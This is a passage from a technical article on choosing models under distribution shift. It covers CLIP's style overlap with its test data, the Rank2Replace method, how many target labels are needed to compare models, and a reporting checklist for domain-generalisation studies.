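Web-scale pretraining makes the problem larger. CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions from the web, does well on sketches and paintings. Earlier work had looked for copies of test images in such training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) asks about style instead, since a model can benefit from seeing other sketches even if it has never seen the test sketches. The study had three steps:

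1. Train a classifier to distinguish natural images from renditions, such as drawings and paintings.
2. Apply it to LAION-400M, a web collection from which the researchers had removed duplicates. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.
3. Train CLIP models on natural images only, on renditions only and on controlled mixtures, then test them on both kinds of image.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* reports that CLIP did much worse on renditions when trained only on natural images. It concludes that examples from the test domains explain a significant part of CLIP's performance, and that web-scale training creates only an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation.

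This overlap helps users, and someone who needs to classify sketches should choose a model pretrained on many of them. But it is a problem for a reader who wants to know whether a training method will work in a domain absent from the pretraining data, such as images from a new type of scanner.

### Whether large pretrained models avoid the choice

Large models haven't removed the need to choose a model. Feng and colleagues use a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to help train a small classifier. A pretrained network splits each image into seven regions, and Qwen3-VL-8B ranks them by relevance to the task. During training, the method keeps the top region, replaces the other six with regions of the same rank from another image, and leaves the label unchanged. The classifier then cannot rely on a background that usually accompanies the label.

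| Classifier, averaged over four datasets | Average-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on pretrained whole-image features | 75.6% | 54.1% |
| Rank2Replace | 80.4% | 65.3% |
| Rank2Replace with IRM | 82.0% | 72.7% |

Pretrained features alone left a gap of more than 20 points between the two measures. Using the large model to classify the images directly did not solve the problem either, since two versions of the small classifier were more accurate.

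The method still depends on the researchers' assumption about what is stable, which they write into the prompt as a description of the relevant evidence. They also choose how often to replace each region. Schedules that sometimes keep lower-ranked regions raised worst-group accuracy by 0.6 to 2.6 points and lowered average-group accuracy by 1.8 to 2.6 points, so the best schedule depends on which measure matters more to the user.

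One of their comparisons is unusually easy to judge. They trained IRM, group DRO and a third method with nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The default version of Rank2Replace beat every combination on both measures, so no rule for selecting among those combinations could have reversed the result.

The evidence on language models is more limited. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with BERT features, ERM averaged 81% accuracy on pairs of sentences but only 69% in the worst group. Yu and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4V lost accuracy under distribution shift. Newer models may do better on the same tests, but anyone who adapts one still has to choose among prompts or fine-tuned versions, and often cannot find out whether its training data included the test domain.

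### What a few target labels buy

Labelling a small sample of the target can replace much of this guesswork. How many labels a user needs depends on how often the candidates differ. Let $d$ be the share of target examples on which exactly one of two models is right, and $\Delta$ the first model's accuracy minus the second's. Each labelled example scores 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates $\Delta$ with variance $(d - \Delta^2)/n$ for $n$ labels, or about $d/n$ when $\Delta$ is small.

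A test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the difference 80% of the time if $\Delta$ is about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. This gives

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\, d}{\Delta^2}$$

On the Colored MNIST target, only shape gives the right label for 67.5% of the images, and only colour does for 2.5%, so $d$ is 0.70 and $\Delta$ is 0.65.

| Comparison | Exactly one right | Accuracy difference | Labels, random images | Labels, only where the models disagree |
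|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour, reversed target | 70% | 65 points | 13 | 9 |
| Two fairly similar models | 10% | 5 points | about 310 | about 30 |
| Two fairly similar models | 10% | 2 points | about 2,000 | about 200 |
| Two very similar models | 3% | 1 point | about 2,400 | about 70 |

The last column applies to problems with two classes, where exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree. $d$ is therefore known from the predictions before anyone labels an image. With more classes, both models can be wrong in different ways, and labelling those images doesn't help choose between them. Labelling only the images the models disagree on also doesn't show how accurate the winner is, which requires a random sample.

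The table supports Chen and colleagues' argument about small target samples, but mainly for Colored MNIST, where a dozen labels can be enough to identify a model that relies on colour. On ordinary image datasets, candidate models often differ in accuracy by a percentage point or two, and a small sample can't reliably rank them. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of the images, even the 500 labels from an average PACS domain are only enough to detect a difference of about 4 points or more.

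The formula is rough in several situations:

- **Very small samples.** For shape and colour, the formula ignores a large $\Delta^2$ and treats a count of about a dozen as normally distributed. The errors nearly cancel here, and an exact calculation gives 12 labels instead of 13.
- **Related examples.** Ten films of one patient contain less information than films of ten patients, so the user should count patients.
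- **Many candidates.** Comparing one model with 44 others, while keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, roughly doubles the number of labels.
- **Rare groups.** The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 of 4,795 training images. If it were equally rare in the target, finding 13 examples would take about 1,100 random labels.

Choosing which of two models to deploy takes less evidence than proving that they differ. For the 2-point difference in the table, about 680 random labels give a 95% chance of picking the better model, and picking the worse one loses only 2 points.

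A model's accuracy should not be measured on the same labels used to choose it. If 45 models were all 80% accurate and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 89% on average on 100 labelled images. Real candidates share many errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but measuring the chosen model on a fresh labelled sample avoids it.

### A checklist for writers and readers

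The following list works for writing a report and for judging one:

1. **The assumed invariance.** Name what should stay the same in the target and what may change, and describe a change that would make the model fail. For Colored MNIST, this could be: "Shape keeps its relation to the label, but colour may not. The model will fail if the target reverses the relation between shape and label."
2. **The data behind each decision.** For the pretrained network, the search ranges, the penalty weight, the stopping point and the final model, say whether the decision used source labels, group labels, target inputs or target labels, and how many.
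3. **The candidate pool.** Give the number of settings, their ranges and any runs left out. In a benchmark, also give the best target accuracy in the pool, so that readers can calculate the regret.
4. **The rule, fixed in advance.** Write down the selection rule before looking at target results, as Zaveri did before testing on new datasets. Report later changes with their reasons.
5. **Results by domain and by seed.** An average can hide mistakes as well as failures. In Chen and colleagues' results for TerraIncognita, oracle selection raises CMA's accuracy at one camera location from 19.0% to 44.7% and lowers it at another from 37.7% to 29.0%. The other three methods show no such pattern. The two oracle figures may have been swapped, which would leave the average unchanged.
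6. **An ERM baseline tuned in the same way.** Give ERM the same network, pretraining, number of trials, selection rule and group labels. If the invariance method has extra settings, let ERM use the same number of trials on its own settings.
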